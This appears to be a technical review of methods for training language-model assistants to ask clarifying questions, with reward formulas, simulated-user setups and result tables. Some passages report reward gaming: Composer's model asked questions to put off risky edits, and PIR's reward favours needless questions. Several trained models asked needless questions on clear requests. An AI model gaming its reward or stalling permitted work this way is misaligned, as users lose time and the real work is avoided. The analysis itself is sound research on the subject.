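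Asking first and drafting at once can both work for an expert, who can answer a precise question and is also more likely to spot a bad draft. A beginner may not know whether to match records by email address or customer number, and may not notice a wrong result if the assistant guesses. The assistant can help by asking about a result instead of a method, such as, "Maria Lopez appears twice with different email addresses. Is she one customer?" This question shows the beginner a small piece of a draft, and answering it takes no knowledge of databases.

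A chat user is usually present and can correct a wrong attempt in the next message, so Anthropic's rule is reasonable for a chat app. There is less reason to apply it to an agent that works overnight. If the agent guesses, it may build hours of work on a mistake, but if it stops to ask, the user may find nothing done in the morning.

OpenAI deals with absent users by having the assistant agree on limits with them before it starts. In its example, a user asks for a business trip to London. The assistant lists what it will book, says it is assuming non-stop flights, proposes a limit of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks for corrections. It can then make the bookings without asking about each one. The agreement should also cover when the assistant must pause, and when it must stop unless the user renews the agreement. For the customer table, the user might let the assistant merge exact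 duplicates until Friday at 9 a.m., but not delete any customers.

Settling these points early fits Gulati and colleagues' finding that information about the goal tends to be most useful near the start of a run. It also avoids repeated requests for approval. OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get used to approving everything. If they do, asking more often would make each approval less meaningful.

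An agreement made at the start can't cover problems that neither side foresees. If the agent discovers at 2 a.m. that many of the duplicates have different billing addresses, it has to decide again whether to guess, ask or set them aside. Under OpenAI's rule, the agent must stay within the agreed limits, even if going beyond them seems to be in the user's interest. It would merge the exact duplicates, leave the others alone, and have a list of them ready when the user returns.

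## Can labels based on the whole conversation teach a model when to ask?

Written rules can tell a model when to ask, but the model also has to learn the habit. Marking each reply on its own teaches that habit badly because a question's benefit comes only later in the conversation. In a method that Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, a question gets its mark only after a user has answered it and the model has replied again.

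The question "Who is the highest paid football player?" illustrates the problem. In May 2024, GPT-4 named the soccer players Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, while Google's Gemini named Joe Burrow, who plays American football. Each answer suits only some of the people who might ask.

The method starts with several simulated users, who send the same request but expect different answers. The model proposes six clarifying questions, and a version trained to answer directly supplies one direct answer. For each question, a small model that knows what each user expects writes that user's reply. The assistant then answers each user separately, and a program checks whether the answer matches the expected one. A question's score is

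users who get the answer they expected / all users

A direct answer is the same for everyone, so its score is the share of users who expected it. The method labels the higher-scoring of two responses as preferred, and if a question ties with a direct answer, it prefers the direct answer. DPO then trains on these labels just as it would on labels from people.

In the invented example with ten annotators, merging the duplicates at once is right for six of them, so the direct answer scores 0.6. If the assistant asks first and then does the right clean-up for all ten, the question scores 1. The question therefore ranks higher under the new label, although eight of the ten annotators chose the direct answer when they saw only the next reply.

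That reversal depends on whether the model follows the replies. If some users say "remove the inactive customers" and the model merges duplicates anyway, asking may again serve only six people, the same number as answering directly, and a tie favors the direct answer. Small models make such mistakes. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, even when models had learned when to ask, the final answers they gave after asking were right only 28% of the time for Llama and 18% for Qwen. Some of these failures began with a question that missed the point, to which the simulated user replied only "irrelevant".

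If a clarifying question helps two or three people in ten and a guess helps six, the label favors the guess. This is the right label for a model that can't use people's replies, but it stops being right once the model gets better at using them, so a developer would have to relabel the responses as training goes on.

The tie rule also puts a very low price on the user's effort. If a question serves seven people and the direct answer serves six, the question wins, although ten people had to answer it and only one more got the right result. Let p be the share of people the direct answer serves and q the share served after the question. With V, L and c as before, asking is better when

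(q − p)(V + L) > c

With the customer-table values (V = 10, L = 4), one extra person in ten is worth 1.4 per user, so the labels should favor the question only if the burden of answering it, c, is less than 1.4. A developer could build this into the labels by requiring q to exceed p by c/(V + L). That margin is 0.07 if c is 1 and 0.36 if c is 5.

### Better questions or better timing?

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on short factual questions that people had typed into Google. They trained three small models on about 64,600 of these questions and tested the models on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that lists the different answers an ambiguous question can have. Of the test questions, 788 were clear and 1,172 were ambiguous, with 3.7 accepted answers on average.

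To isolate the effect of the labels, they ran DPO on the same candidate questions with labels from either the outcome of the simulated conversation or Starling, a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the expected answers that it finds.

| Model | Never asks | Always asks, single-reply labels | Always asks, outcome labels | Chooses when to ask, outcome labels |
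|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.4 | 28.3 | 32.8 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.7 | 30.9 | 36.5 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.4 | 29.5 | 33.9 | 24.6 |

Outcome labels raised the score by 4.4 to 5.6 points over single-reply labels, which the paper reports as a gain of 4–5%. This gain comes from models that ask about every request, including the clear ones. The gain is therefore good evidence that outcome labels teach a model to ask better questions, but it doesn't show whether they teach a model when to ask.

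The models that could choose asked clarifying questions about 56 to 61% of the test questions, and scored 7 to 9 points lower than the models that always asked. They also scored lower on clear questions, where Llama 2 scored about 25 when it never asked, 29 when it chose and 38 when it always asked. A clear question has only one reading, so the extra points can't come from finding out which reading the user meant.

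The most likely source is the simulated user, who knows the expected answer and can give hints. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow the search without stating it. A real user who asks who won a race doesn't know the answer and can't give such hints. The gains in the table may therefore overstate how much real users' replies would help.

A second model also wrote the final answers in these tests. When Zhang and colleagues combined the two into one model, as a real assistant would need, the always-asking models' scores fell to 28.7, 34.6 and 31.4, still well above the scores for never asking.

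The paper's abstract reports a 3% gain over existing methods in deciding when to ask. Answering at once counts as correct when the question is clear and the model's direct answer would be right. With Llama 2, the trained model decided correctly in 61.9% of cases, compared with 60.1% for a method that prompts the model to reason about ambiguity first and 57.7% for a separate classifier trained to recognise ambiguous questions. Across the three models, the decisions were 3.6 to 6.5 points better than asking equally often at random.

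The trained model, however, was hardly better than chance at picking out the questions that people had labelled ambiguous (53.7% against 52.1%, while the classifier reached 59.0%). This is only partly a failure, because the labels favour asking where an answer would help this particular model, and clarifying won't help if the model doesn't know the facts under any reading. But choosing when to ask raised Llama 2's F1 score by only 0.9 points over asking at random.

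Short factual questions also don't test most of the customer-table problem. The assistant could ask for clarification only once, had no files to search, and did no work that a late answer could make useless. Every wrong answer counted the same, so the labels had no equivalent of a much worse mistake, such as deleting a table without a backup.

A factual reply can also easily cover two readings. The training data treat the weight of a 2004 Chevrolet Cavalier in kilograms and in pounds as different answers, and a reply that gave both would satisfy everyone without a question. In the experiment, though, each direct answer could cover only one reading. An assistant can't both delete the inactive customers and keep them, so questions could be worth more for requests like that than for factual ones.

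### Learning from complete conversations

When a request has no single right answer, labels must use another measure of success. *STaR-GATE* uses the probability of a good final reply. Its data combine 550 everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, with 110 invented people. GPT-4 sees each person's description and writes an ideal reply for them. For Zara, an astrophysicist at a remote station in the Andes, the ideal reply advises her to check her internet connection because the interview will probably be online.

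The assistant, Mistral 7B, doesn't see the description. It has ten conversations with a larger model that plays Zara, asking between one and three questions in each. Training keeps the conversation with the highest value of

log P(ideal reply | request, conversation)

as calculated by the original, untrained model. A question about where Zara lives would raise this value, because her answer makes advice about the connection more likely. The assistant then learns to reproduce the questions it asked in the best conversations, along with its own final replies, and the process repeats with other requests and people.

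After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's final replies to the original model's on 72% of requests. When weaker models played the user, the figure was 65% after two rounds with one and peaked at 62% with another. Most of the improvement came from making better use of the user's answers. When the original model wrote the final replies from the trained model's conversations, its replies won at most 57% of the time.

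Two failed variants support the same conclusion. A model trained only on the questions stopped answering and kept asking. Another, trained on GPT-4's ideal replies, began to make up personal details because those replies used facts the person had never mentioned in the conversation.

Probability is a less precise measure than a correct answer. The ideal replies became more likely over the rounds even when the answers came from the wrong person, so part of the score reflects generally useful conversation. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar measure on their factual questions, and all three models had F1 scores 0.6 to 5.6 points lower than with checking the final answer.

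Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, object that keeping only the best conversation throws information away. Suppose three conversations about the same request score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. *STaR-GATE* trains on the first and ignores the others. Pairwise labels also lose the size of the gaps. Mukherjee and colleagues train on all three conversations and maximise the average of

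reward × log P(everything the assistant wrote)

The best conversation then influences the model three times as strongly as the worst. A second version subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives weights of +1, 0 and −1, so the model learns to avoid what it did in the worst conversation. Both versions use conversations collected once, at the start, so training is about as simple as ordinary fine-tuning. But the further the model moves from where it started, the less the formula guarantees about the true average reward.

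The second version had the highest accuracy in 7 of 12 tests and ranked in the top two in 10. On school science questions, it answered 80% correctly, compared with 70% for training on the best conversations only. But despite the paper's title, these tests provide almost no evidence about clarifying questions, because the simulated user was a fixed script with no missing facts to supply. It asked for a solution, told the assistant to think harder, and then asked for a final answer.

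Some of the improvement over the untrained model may also come from answer format. On a set of exam questions, accuracy rose from 28% to 71% with the first version, but GPT-4o, which supplied the training reward, rated the untrained model's conversations slightly higher overall (5.87 against 5.59 out of 10). The untrained model may often have reached the right answer without stating it in a form the checking program accepted.

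### Looking a few turns ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, give every reply in a conversation its own score, based on what is likely to follow. A model that plays the user continues the conversation from that reply several times, usually for two more turns. The reply's reward is the average, over these continuations, of

task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement

The tokens are those the user has to read or write, λ is the penalty per token, and a language model rates engagement from 0 to 1.

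In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply contains code that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user never requested. The other reply asks about such choices first. A helpfulness judge shown only the two replies rates the code higher. A test of task success gives both zero, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. When the reward takes into account the next two or three turns, the question scores much higher, because the user's answers lead to a correct function.

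The trained model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, did better than the same model with an instruction to ask questions:

| Measure | Original model | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document (0 to 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passed the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct solutions to maths problems | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is the average of three relative increases from the middle column to the last. The absolute gains are 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points, and scores on code and maths started low. Conversations also became 8 to 18% shorter.

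Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. CollabLLM's users were 17.6% more satisfied than the original model's and finished 10.4% sooner. They also finished 15.6% sooner than people whose assistant had only been told to ask questions. That assistant often asked needless ones. Training on later turns therefore seems to teach a model something that an instruction to ask doesn't.

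However, the study suited an assistant that asks questions, because participants began with only a rough idea and had to continue for at least eight turns, so they could not stop after the first draft. Even so, one CollabLLM user complained about having to repeat information.

### What a question costs during training

The methods differ most in how they penalize taking up the user's time. CollabLLM's penalty is based on token count, so it is much smaller for a one-line question than for a long draft, although some users would rather skim a draft than think about a question. The penalty also stops rising once λ × tokens reaches 1, so further turns add nothing to it. It doesn't include the time the assistant waits for a reply.

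Mukherjee and colleagues propose multiplying the final score by a discount γ for every question, and warn that without some penalty an agent could keep asking forever. With γ at 0.9, a question that leads to the right result for everyone scores 0.9, which is better than a guess that suits 60% of users but worse than one that suits 95%. They didn't test the discount, because all their conversations had three steps.

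*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* uses the user's patience instead. It trains Qwen3-8B to write prompts for an image generator. The training data start from a very detailed description of an image. One model splits the description into separate details, each with a weight for its importance, and another hides some of them and writes a short request from the rest. The assistant questions a simulated user who knows the full description, and its reward is

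weight of the hidden details it recovers / weight of all the hidden details

Suppose the request is for a family at breakfast, and the hidden details are the table (0.9), the food (0.3) and the light (0.3). A question about the table earns 0.6 and one about the food earns 0.2. Some simulated users stop answering without warning after a few questions, so the assistant does best to ask about the table first, even though no individual question is penalized.

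In a preregistered study with 76 participants and 456 sessions, the trained assistant also helped real users match a reference image significantly better, while asking fewer questions and taking less time. This is the strongest evidence so far that training with simulated users can improve both the questions and the result. Images are an easier case, though, because users can see at once what is wrong and ask for another.

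### Does the model still answer clear requests at once?

A model that learns to ask can also learn to ask too much, and most of these studies wouldn't reveal it.

| Method | How far ahead it looks | Who plays the user | What a turn costs | Clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome labels | One question and the final answer | A model that knows the expected answer | Nothing, but direct answers win ties | Decisions slightly better than random |
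| STaR-GATE | Up to three questions and the final reply | A model with a personal description | Nothing | Not tested |
| Reward-weighted fine-tuning | The whole conversation, three steps in the tests | A fixed script | Nothing in the tests, though the paper proposes a discount | Not tested |
| CollabLLM | Usually two more turns | A model with a hidden goal | A charge per token, up to a limit | More needless questions |
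| Hidden image details | Until the assistant or the user stops | A model that knows the full description | The user may stop answering | None in training |

Wu and colleagues tested the version of CollabLLM trained on coding, without further training, on questions about short texts. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original model. But it also asked needless questions nearly three times as often, answering only 72.3% of the clear questions directly, compared with 90.4% for the original.

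If both kinds of mistake count equally, this is an improvement only when more than about a third of questions are ambiguous, because the gain is 36.6 points on ambiguous questions and the loss is 18.1 points on clear ones. Failing to ask before deleting customers does far more harm than asking needlessly, which would lower that threshold. The threshold could be higher for quick factual questions.

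Part of the remedy is to include complete requests in training and to prefer a direct answer when it serves everyone. The tie rule does this, and it is the only one of these methods whose labels compare asking with answering at once on the same clear request. Every request in the image data is missing at least one detail, so the assistant trained on them never practises on a request that is best answered without asking.

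### Newer simulators and real users

Other work changes the simulated user or how the model practises with it. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) distinguishes training on stored conversations from training in which the model's own replies affect what comes next. A model that learns only from stored conversations may never practise recovering from its own bad questions. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) takes the reward from the simulated user. Small assistants trained this way met more of the test's requirements than those trained on an outside judge's scores, and their training needed much less computing.

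Making simulated users less helpful doesn't necessarily improve training. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trains tool-using agents and has simulated users withhold information that the reward depends on. None of the training schedules it considers served such users better than training with forthcoming users did.

The methods in the table have trained only assistants with up to 8 billion parameters. Larger models may benefit more, because asking beats guessing more often when a model makes good use of the replies. Cursor's plan to train Composer on the outcomes of longer jobs would apply a similar idea to real users. With a simulated user, the label compares the results of guessing and asking, but a real user sees only one of them, so the developer has to estimate the other result from other people's conversations.

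## Can a reward for the question itself teach a model to ask well?

When an assistant asks several questions before it finishes a job, a single score for the result doesn't show which question helped. Suppose it asks who maintains the customer table, then asks whether to merge duplicates or remove inactive customers, and then does the right clean-up. Only the second question helped. But GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, normally gives every word of an attempt the same credit, so both questions become more likely. If the assistant asks the right question and then makes an unrelated mistake, both the question and the mistake become less likely.

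Over many tasks, the useful question appears in more of the successful attempts, so a final score can eventually separate it from the useless one. Progress is slow because each group of attempts is small. Suppose the useful question raises the success rate from 60% to 90%, and the model asks it in four of eight attempts. The true difference is 30 points, but chance typically moves the measured difference by about 29 points either way. The useless question has no real effect, but chance moves its measured difference by about as much, so in many groups it will look at least as good as the useful one.

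Four designs from 2026 deal with this by giving questions a reward of their own.

### Measuring what the reply adds

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward a question by how much the user's reply helps a model predict the right answer. One of their examples is "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", asked about a table that lists both 2018 and 2019. Their method, CIGAsk, uses a frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change. The copy calculates the probability of the right answer with the user's reply in the conversation and again with the reply removed. The question's gain is

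gain = ln P(right answer | with the reply) − ln P(right answer | without the reply)

If the assistant asks which period the user means, and the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If it asks for "more context" and the user just repeats the request, the probability stays at 0.2 and the gain is 0. If a misleading reply lowers the probability, the gain is negative.

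CIGAsk limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3, so the reward for the useful question is about 0.42, compared with up to 1 for the final answer. Training credits the gain to the question itself and compares it with the gains from other questions about the same request, so a slightly useful question can lose out to a much better one.

The logarithm measures how many times more likely the right answer becomes. A reply that raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.04 also earns 1.39, though the assistant will still almost certainly be wrong. With the earlier values for the customer table (10 for the right clean-up, −4 for the wrong one), the rise from 0.2 to 0.8 is worth 0.6 × 14 = 8.4, while the rise from 0.01 to 0.04 is worth only 0.42. The gain therefore ranks questions about one request well, because they start from much the same probability, but it is a poor guide to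 whether any of them is worth the user's effort.

The scoring model has to stay frozen because otherwise each training step would change the score as well as the questions. The same question and reply could score 1.39 early in training and much less later, only because the model had become more confident in the answer without the reply. The model could also raise its score by becoming less confident without the reply, which wouldn't help users. When Li and colleagues let the model in training do the scoring, its F1 score on questions about financial tables fell from 79.5 to 60.7, and it asked clarifying questions on 23% of the ambiguous requests instead of 87%.

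A reward for questions can't teach a model that never asks any, and the starting model never did. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus based on the dataset's labels. On an ambiguous request, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. On a clear request, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for not asking. Even a useless question about an ambiguous request therefore scores 0.6 higher than no question, before counting its effect on the answer.

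The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4o as the simulated user. It knew the intended reading but had instructions to give no figures, answer only what the assistant asked, and push back on vague questions. These are the larger model's results on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text:

| Training | F1, all requests | F1, after asking | Asked, ambiguous | Asked, clear |
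|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example conversations only | 58.1 | – | 0% | 0% |
| Plus a score for the final answer | 68.3 | 65.7 | 9% | 4% |
| Plus the gain | 73.6 | 73.3 | 17% | 4% |
| Plus the bonus, without the gain | 74.4 | 70.0 | 76% | 17% |
| Plus both (CIGAsk) | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87% | 26% |

The bonus mainly changed how often the model asked, and the gain mainly improved what it learned from asking. The gain mattered more for the 3-billion-parameter model. Without it, the model asked about as often, but its scores after asking fell to nearly zero.

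Prompting did much worse than training. A prompt that made the untrained model ask every time scored 17.7. One that let it choose scored 48.1, but the model asked more often about clear requests than about ambiguous ones. The strongest earlier training method, SGP, had a reported score of 72.6 with Google's Gemma 2 9B. CIGAsk scored 77.4 with the same model, though SGP's test had equal numbers of ambiguous and clear requests, while only 16% of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous.

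All of CIGAsk's figures come from single training runs. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered F1 to 70.3, a bigger drop than removing the gain caused. Either the method is very sensitive to that setting or repeated runs vary a lot, so the smaller differences in the table need more runs to confirm them.

### A bonus that requires a right answer

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, reward questions only when the final answer is right. Their method is called Proactive Interactive Reasoning (PIR). With B as the base score, E as efficiency and H as helpfulness, a run earns

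- B × (1 + E × H) if the model asked and the answer is right
- B if the answer is right without a question
- 0 if the answer is wrong

With a base score of 1, efficiency of 0.8 and helpfulness of 0.5, a correct run earns 1.4 with questions and 1 without. A run with good questions but a wrong answer earns nothing.

Efficiency depends on the number of questions n and the maximum allowed, N:

E = (N − n) / (N − 1)

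Asking one question gives an efficiency of 1, so it carries no penalty. With the limit of five questions used in the experiments, two questions give 0.75 and five give 0. GPT-4o-mini rates helpfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the question fits the user's intent, is useful and is clear. Its instructions don't include whether the question was necessary. At a helpfulness of 0.5, a right answer gets a reward of 1.5 after one question and 1.375 after two.

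As written, then, this reward favors needless questions. Suppose a request is complete and the model answers correctly 90% of the time, whether or not it asks. Answering at once earns 0.9 on average, while asking one question rated 0.5 earns 1.35. Asking would still earn more if it lowered the chance of a right answer to 61%. The model does earn a reward for answering clear queries directly, as Chen and colleagues write, but the same right answer earns more after a question unless the judge rates the question at zero. The tie rule in the outcome labels, which favors a direct answer when a question adds nothing, would remove this incentive.

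Their ablations, which remove parts of the reward, look more favourable. On vague maths problems, the model trained with the full reward got 32.7% of answers right and took 1.80 turns on average. Without the bonus for questions, it took more turns (2.04) and got fewer answers right (27.5%). With the helpfulness factor but not the efficiency factor, it took 2.63 turns, and with efficiency alone, accuracy fell to 25.1%. Helpfulness and efficiency therefore balance each other on these problems. But every conversation began with a deliberately vague request, so the ablations don't show what the bonus does when a request is already clear.

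PIR starts from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. To create example conversations, Chen and colleagues found the sentences where a larger model's reasoning was least certain, and had GPT-4o-mini insert a question and a reply there. Reinforcement learning followed, with Llama 3.1 8B as the simulated user. They report these results:

| Model | Maths, correct | Code, passed tests | Documents, similarity to target |
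|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing method on each task | 22.9% | 19.7% | 28.0 |
| Reasoning model before training | 15.2% | 9.1% | 34.9 |
| After example conversations | 9.7% | 9.1% | 24.8 |
| After the reward, without a separate user | 20.8% | 10.9% | 41.1 |
| After the reward, with a simulated user (PIR) | 32.7% | 22.9% | 41.4 |

The examples taught the model to ask but not to use the reply. In one case, it asked for a missing equation, received it, and then repeated its objection that the user had said only "some equation". Reinforcement learning corrected this. Having a user to ask added about 12 points in maths and code but almost nothing in document editing, where a version trained without a separate user did just as well. The abstract claims "up to 32.70% higher accuracy", but 32.70% is the score itself, and the improvement over the best existing method was 9.8 points.

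### Which missing facts are worth asking for

Before designing a reward, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured which kinds of information missing from a bug report affect a coding agent's success. They sorted the gaps in 112 vague reports into six categories, such as error messages, steps to reproduce the fault, and software versions. They then had GPT-5 rewrite complete reports, leaving out randomly chosen categories. Across 700 rewritten reports, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

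They divided the effect among the categories using Shapley values, a method from game theory that credits each category with the average amount it adds over every possible order of adding them. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time with neither error messages nor version numbers, 35% with error messages alone, 25% with version numbers alone, and 44% with both. Error messages add 15 percentage points if they come first and 19 if they come second, so their value is 17. Version numbers add 5 or 9, so their value is 7. The two values add up to the full rise of 24 points.

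In the study, the values came from statistical models that predicted success from the categories present in each report. The researchers scaled them into weights that add up to 1:

| Missing information | Weight | Share of GPT-5's questions | Share of CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| Implementation details | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Version and environment | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
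| Steps to reproduce | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behaviour | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

The margins of error overlap, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat the order as only a trend. The weights are also averages over many bugs, so a relevant question about an error message always earns 0.340, even for a report where the message is useless.

The user also has to be able to answer the question. The researchers count a question as answerable if the complete report contains the answer and the vague report doesn't. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could copy, observe or run, such as a stack trace, the program's record of where it failed. Unanswerable ones often asked about the program's internals, such as the order in which its components run.

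Their model, CLARITI, has 8 billion parameters and only writes questions. It asks them all at once, a simulated user replies, and a separate agent repairs the code. Its reward is

(new + distinct + answerable + relevant) / 4

"New" is the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer. "Distinct" is the share that differ from each other and from questions about other reports. If either share falls below one half, the later parts of the reward are zero. "Relevant" is the average weight of the questions' categories.

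Averaging discourages extra questions even without an explicit penalty. A single new, distinct and answerable question about the error gets a score of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.34)/4 = 0.835. Adding an equally good question about how to reproduce the fault lowers the score to 0.810, even if the agent needs both answers. Training nevertheless raised the average number of questions from 1.5 to 3.0.

| Source of questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
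|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| Model trained only on examples | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI recovered 14.4 of the 19.2 points that the agent lost to missing information. It matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions; its 1.2-point lead amounts to only three bugs out of 250. GPT-5 had instructions to limit its questions but no fixed maximum. In tests by Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, a cap of three questions kept most of the benefit of asking, so a cap might achieve part of CLARITI's reduction without training. A judge model found only 37% of CLARITI's questions answerable, so CLARITI got roughly one usable answer per report.

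Rewarding the model directly for repaired code, though simpler in principle, would have required running a coding agent for up to 30 steps to score each set of questions. The result still wouldn't have shown which question helped.

### Checklists for missing details and false premises

A request can also contain a false claim that the assistant should correct before answering. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) gives the example of a user who says that the diabetes drug metformin works mainly by stimulating insulin secretion, and asks why it rarely causes low blood sugar. The assistant should point out that metformin mainly reduces the liver's glucose production.

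Zhao and colleagues convert ordinary exam questions into two kinds of conversation. In one, a language model removes details and lists what it removed. In the other, it adds false claims and lists those. The lists serve as checklists for both their test, AskBench, and their training. At each turn before the last, the model earns or loses:

- −2 for giving a final answer
- −0.8 for a question that addresses nothing on the checklist
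- 0.8 for a question that addresses part of it
- 1 for a question that addresses all of it

On the last turn, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and asking yet another question loses 2.

This reward penalizes guessing much more than PIR's does. A model loses 2 for answering early even if the answer is right, so it can't benefit from a lucky guess. To earn the highest reward for a question, the model must cover the whole checklist in one message, and the checklists for missing details averaged 3.7 items in a sample of 50. A model can therefore learn to send few messages that each take the user considerable effort to answer.

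Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B separately on each kind of conversation. In the table, "settled" is the share of final answers given after every checklist item had been resolved, and "needless" is the share of conversations in which the model asked at least one question after that point.

| Model | Missing details: right | Settled | Needless | False premises: right | Settled | Needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
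| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 33% | 21% | 0% | 44% | 19% | 1% |
| Trained on missing details | 62% | 68% | 3% | 63% | 64% | 21% |
| Trained on false premises | 62% | 81% | 14% | 55% | 89% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained | 57% | 12% | 0% | 84% | 75% | 3% |

Training nearly doubled the share of right answers when details were missing. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, got 57% right while completing only 12% of the checklists, so many of the removed details can't have been essential. Gemini did far better than either trained model on false premises. The model trained to correct false premises asked needless questions in nearly half its conversations. It dealt with more of the false claims but got fewer answers right than the model trained on missing details, so completing a checklist evidently doesn't guarantee a right answer.

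A model trained on example conversations from the same pipeline correctly answered 43% of questions that had missing details, and its score on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, fell by more than half. The reward-trained model improved on both, which is good evidence for using rewards here instead of examples alone.

### What happens when the request is complete

The four rewards differ most in how they treat a needless question and a guess:

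| Design | Needless question | Guess without asking | Extra questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk | Loses 0.3 if the label says the request is clear | Loses 0.3 if the label says it is ambiguous | No direct penalty in the main tests |
| PIR | Still earns a bonus if the judge rates it helpful | Loses reward only if wrong | The bonus shrinks after the first question |
| CLARITI | Scores lower if the report contains the answer | No penalty for a wrong guess in the code | Weaker questions lower the average |
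| AskBench training | Loses 0.8 if it addresses nothing on the checklist | Loses 2, even if right | Loses 2 for still asking on the last turn |

Composer's reward let questions replace the work, and the model asked them to put off risky edits. None of these four designs allows that, because CLARITI leaves the work to another agent and the other three score the final answer. But a model can still learn to ask a needless question before it does the work.

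CIGAsk directly penalises unnecessary questions, yet its Qwen model asked questions about 26% of the clear requests in PACIFIC. Clear requests are so common there that about six in ten of the conversations in which it asked would have needed no question. With the same training, Gemma asked questions about 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones. The reward therefore doesn't always lead to over-asking, though the researchers don't explain why the two models differ so much.

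PIR asked about 49% of the ambiguous questions on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. It answered 71% of the clear questions directly, compared with 96% for GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues average the two rates, which puts PIR ahead, with 60.0% correct decisions against 55.5%. However, Li and colleagues also used this dataset and list only 22% of its questions as ambiguous. With that mix, PIR would decide correctly about 66% of the time and GPT-4o about 78%. PIR would then be better only if failing to ask did more than about 2.6 times as much harm as asking needlessly.

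The checklist training had a similar effect. On IN3, a set of tasks for agents, the untrained model answered every clear task directly. It answered 62.5% of them directly after training on missing details, and 50% after training on false premises. These percentages suggest that the test had only about eight clear tasks, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. A drop is what one would expect from training in which every request has a fault and every early answer loses 2 points. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report no test of CLARITI on complete bug reports.

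Training mostly preserved the models' general knowledge. When told to answer at once, CIGAsk scored slightly higher than the original Qwen on two sets of trivia questions. PIR's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at 60%. Of the two models trained with checklists, the one trained on missing details rose from 76% to 78% on a mathematics test, while the one trained on false premises fell to 72%. The false-premises model also reached 99.2% on medical exam questions, up from 65.3% and higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. That result needs an independent check, because the same model marked the test and supplied the training reward.

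### New subjects and real users

Some of the skill carries over to new subjects. After training on mathematics and medicine, the AskBench model for missing details improved from 9% to 46% on vague versions of graduate-level science questions, and from 32% to 54% on the mathematics problems in *QuestBench*. CIGAsk's results on passages and general-knowledge questions are weaker evidence of transfer, since the researchers retrained it on each dataset. Without retraining, it did ask sensible questions about a few trivia items, such as which year someone meant by "who won oscar for best director this month". CLARITI's test used different software projects from its training, but the same kind of task.

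PIR's results show how a simulated user can make transfer look better than it is. After training on mathematics, the model scored 26% on trivia when Llama 3.1 8B played the user and 46% when GPT-4o-mini did. GPT-4o-mini answers 81% of the same questions correctly on its own, so it may have supplied facts that a real user wouldn't know.

An unreliable user can instead make a good question look worthless. Li and colleagues repeated CIGAsk's training with a small Qwen model as the user. In a check of eight replies, only one matched what the user was supposed to mean. The trained assistant then asked for clarification on 46% of ambiguous requests instead of 87%, and its F1 score fell to 67.7. Real users also misremember and misunderstand, so training on their replies would need a way to avoid penalizing the assistant for their mistakes. CLARITI's answerability test has a different weakness. It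 counts a request for a screenshot as unanswerable if the original report didn't contain the information, even though the user might easily be able to take one.

Only Chen and colleagues tested their model with people. Eight participants made about 500 comparisons on mathematics problems with a missing fact. They preferred PIR in 52% of comparisons with the original reasoning model and the original in 20%, with the rest tied. Against an ordinary chat model, they preferred PIR in 35% and the chat model in 22%. The participants came from the research group, and every problem needed a question, so the study doesn't show how people would react to an assistant that also asks questions when nothing is missing.

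None of the four rewards depends on how much damage a wrong guess would do, and neither do the labels based on whole conversations. Training could account for this damage by multiplying the penalty for a wrong result by the harm it would cause, and subtracting a fixed amount for each question.
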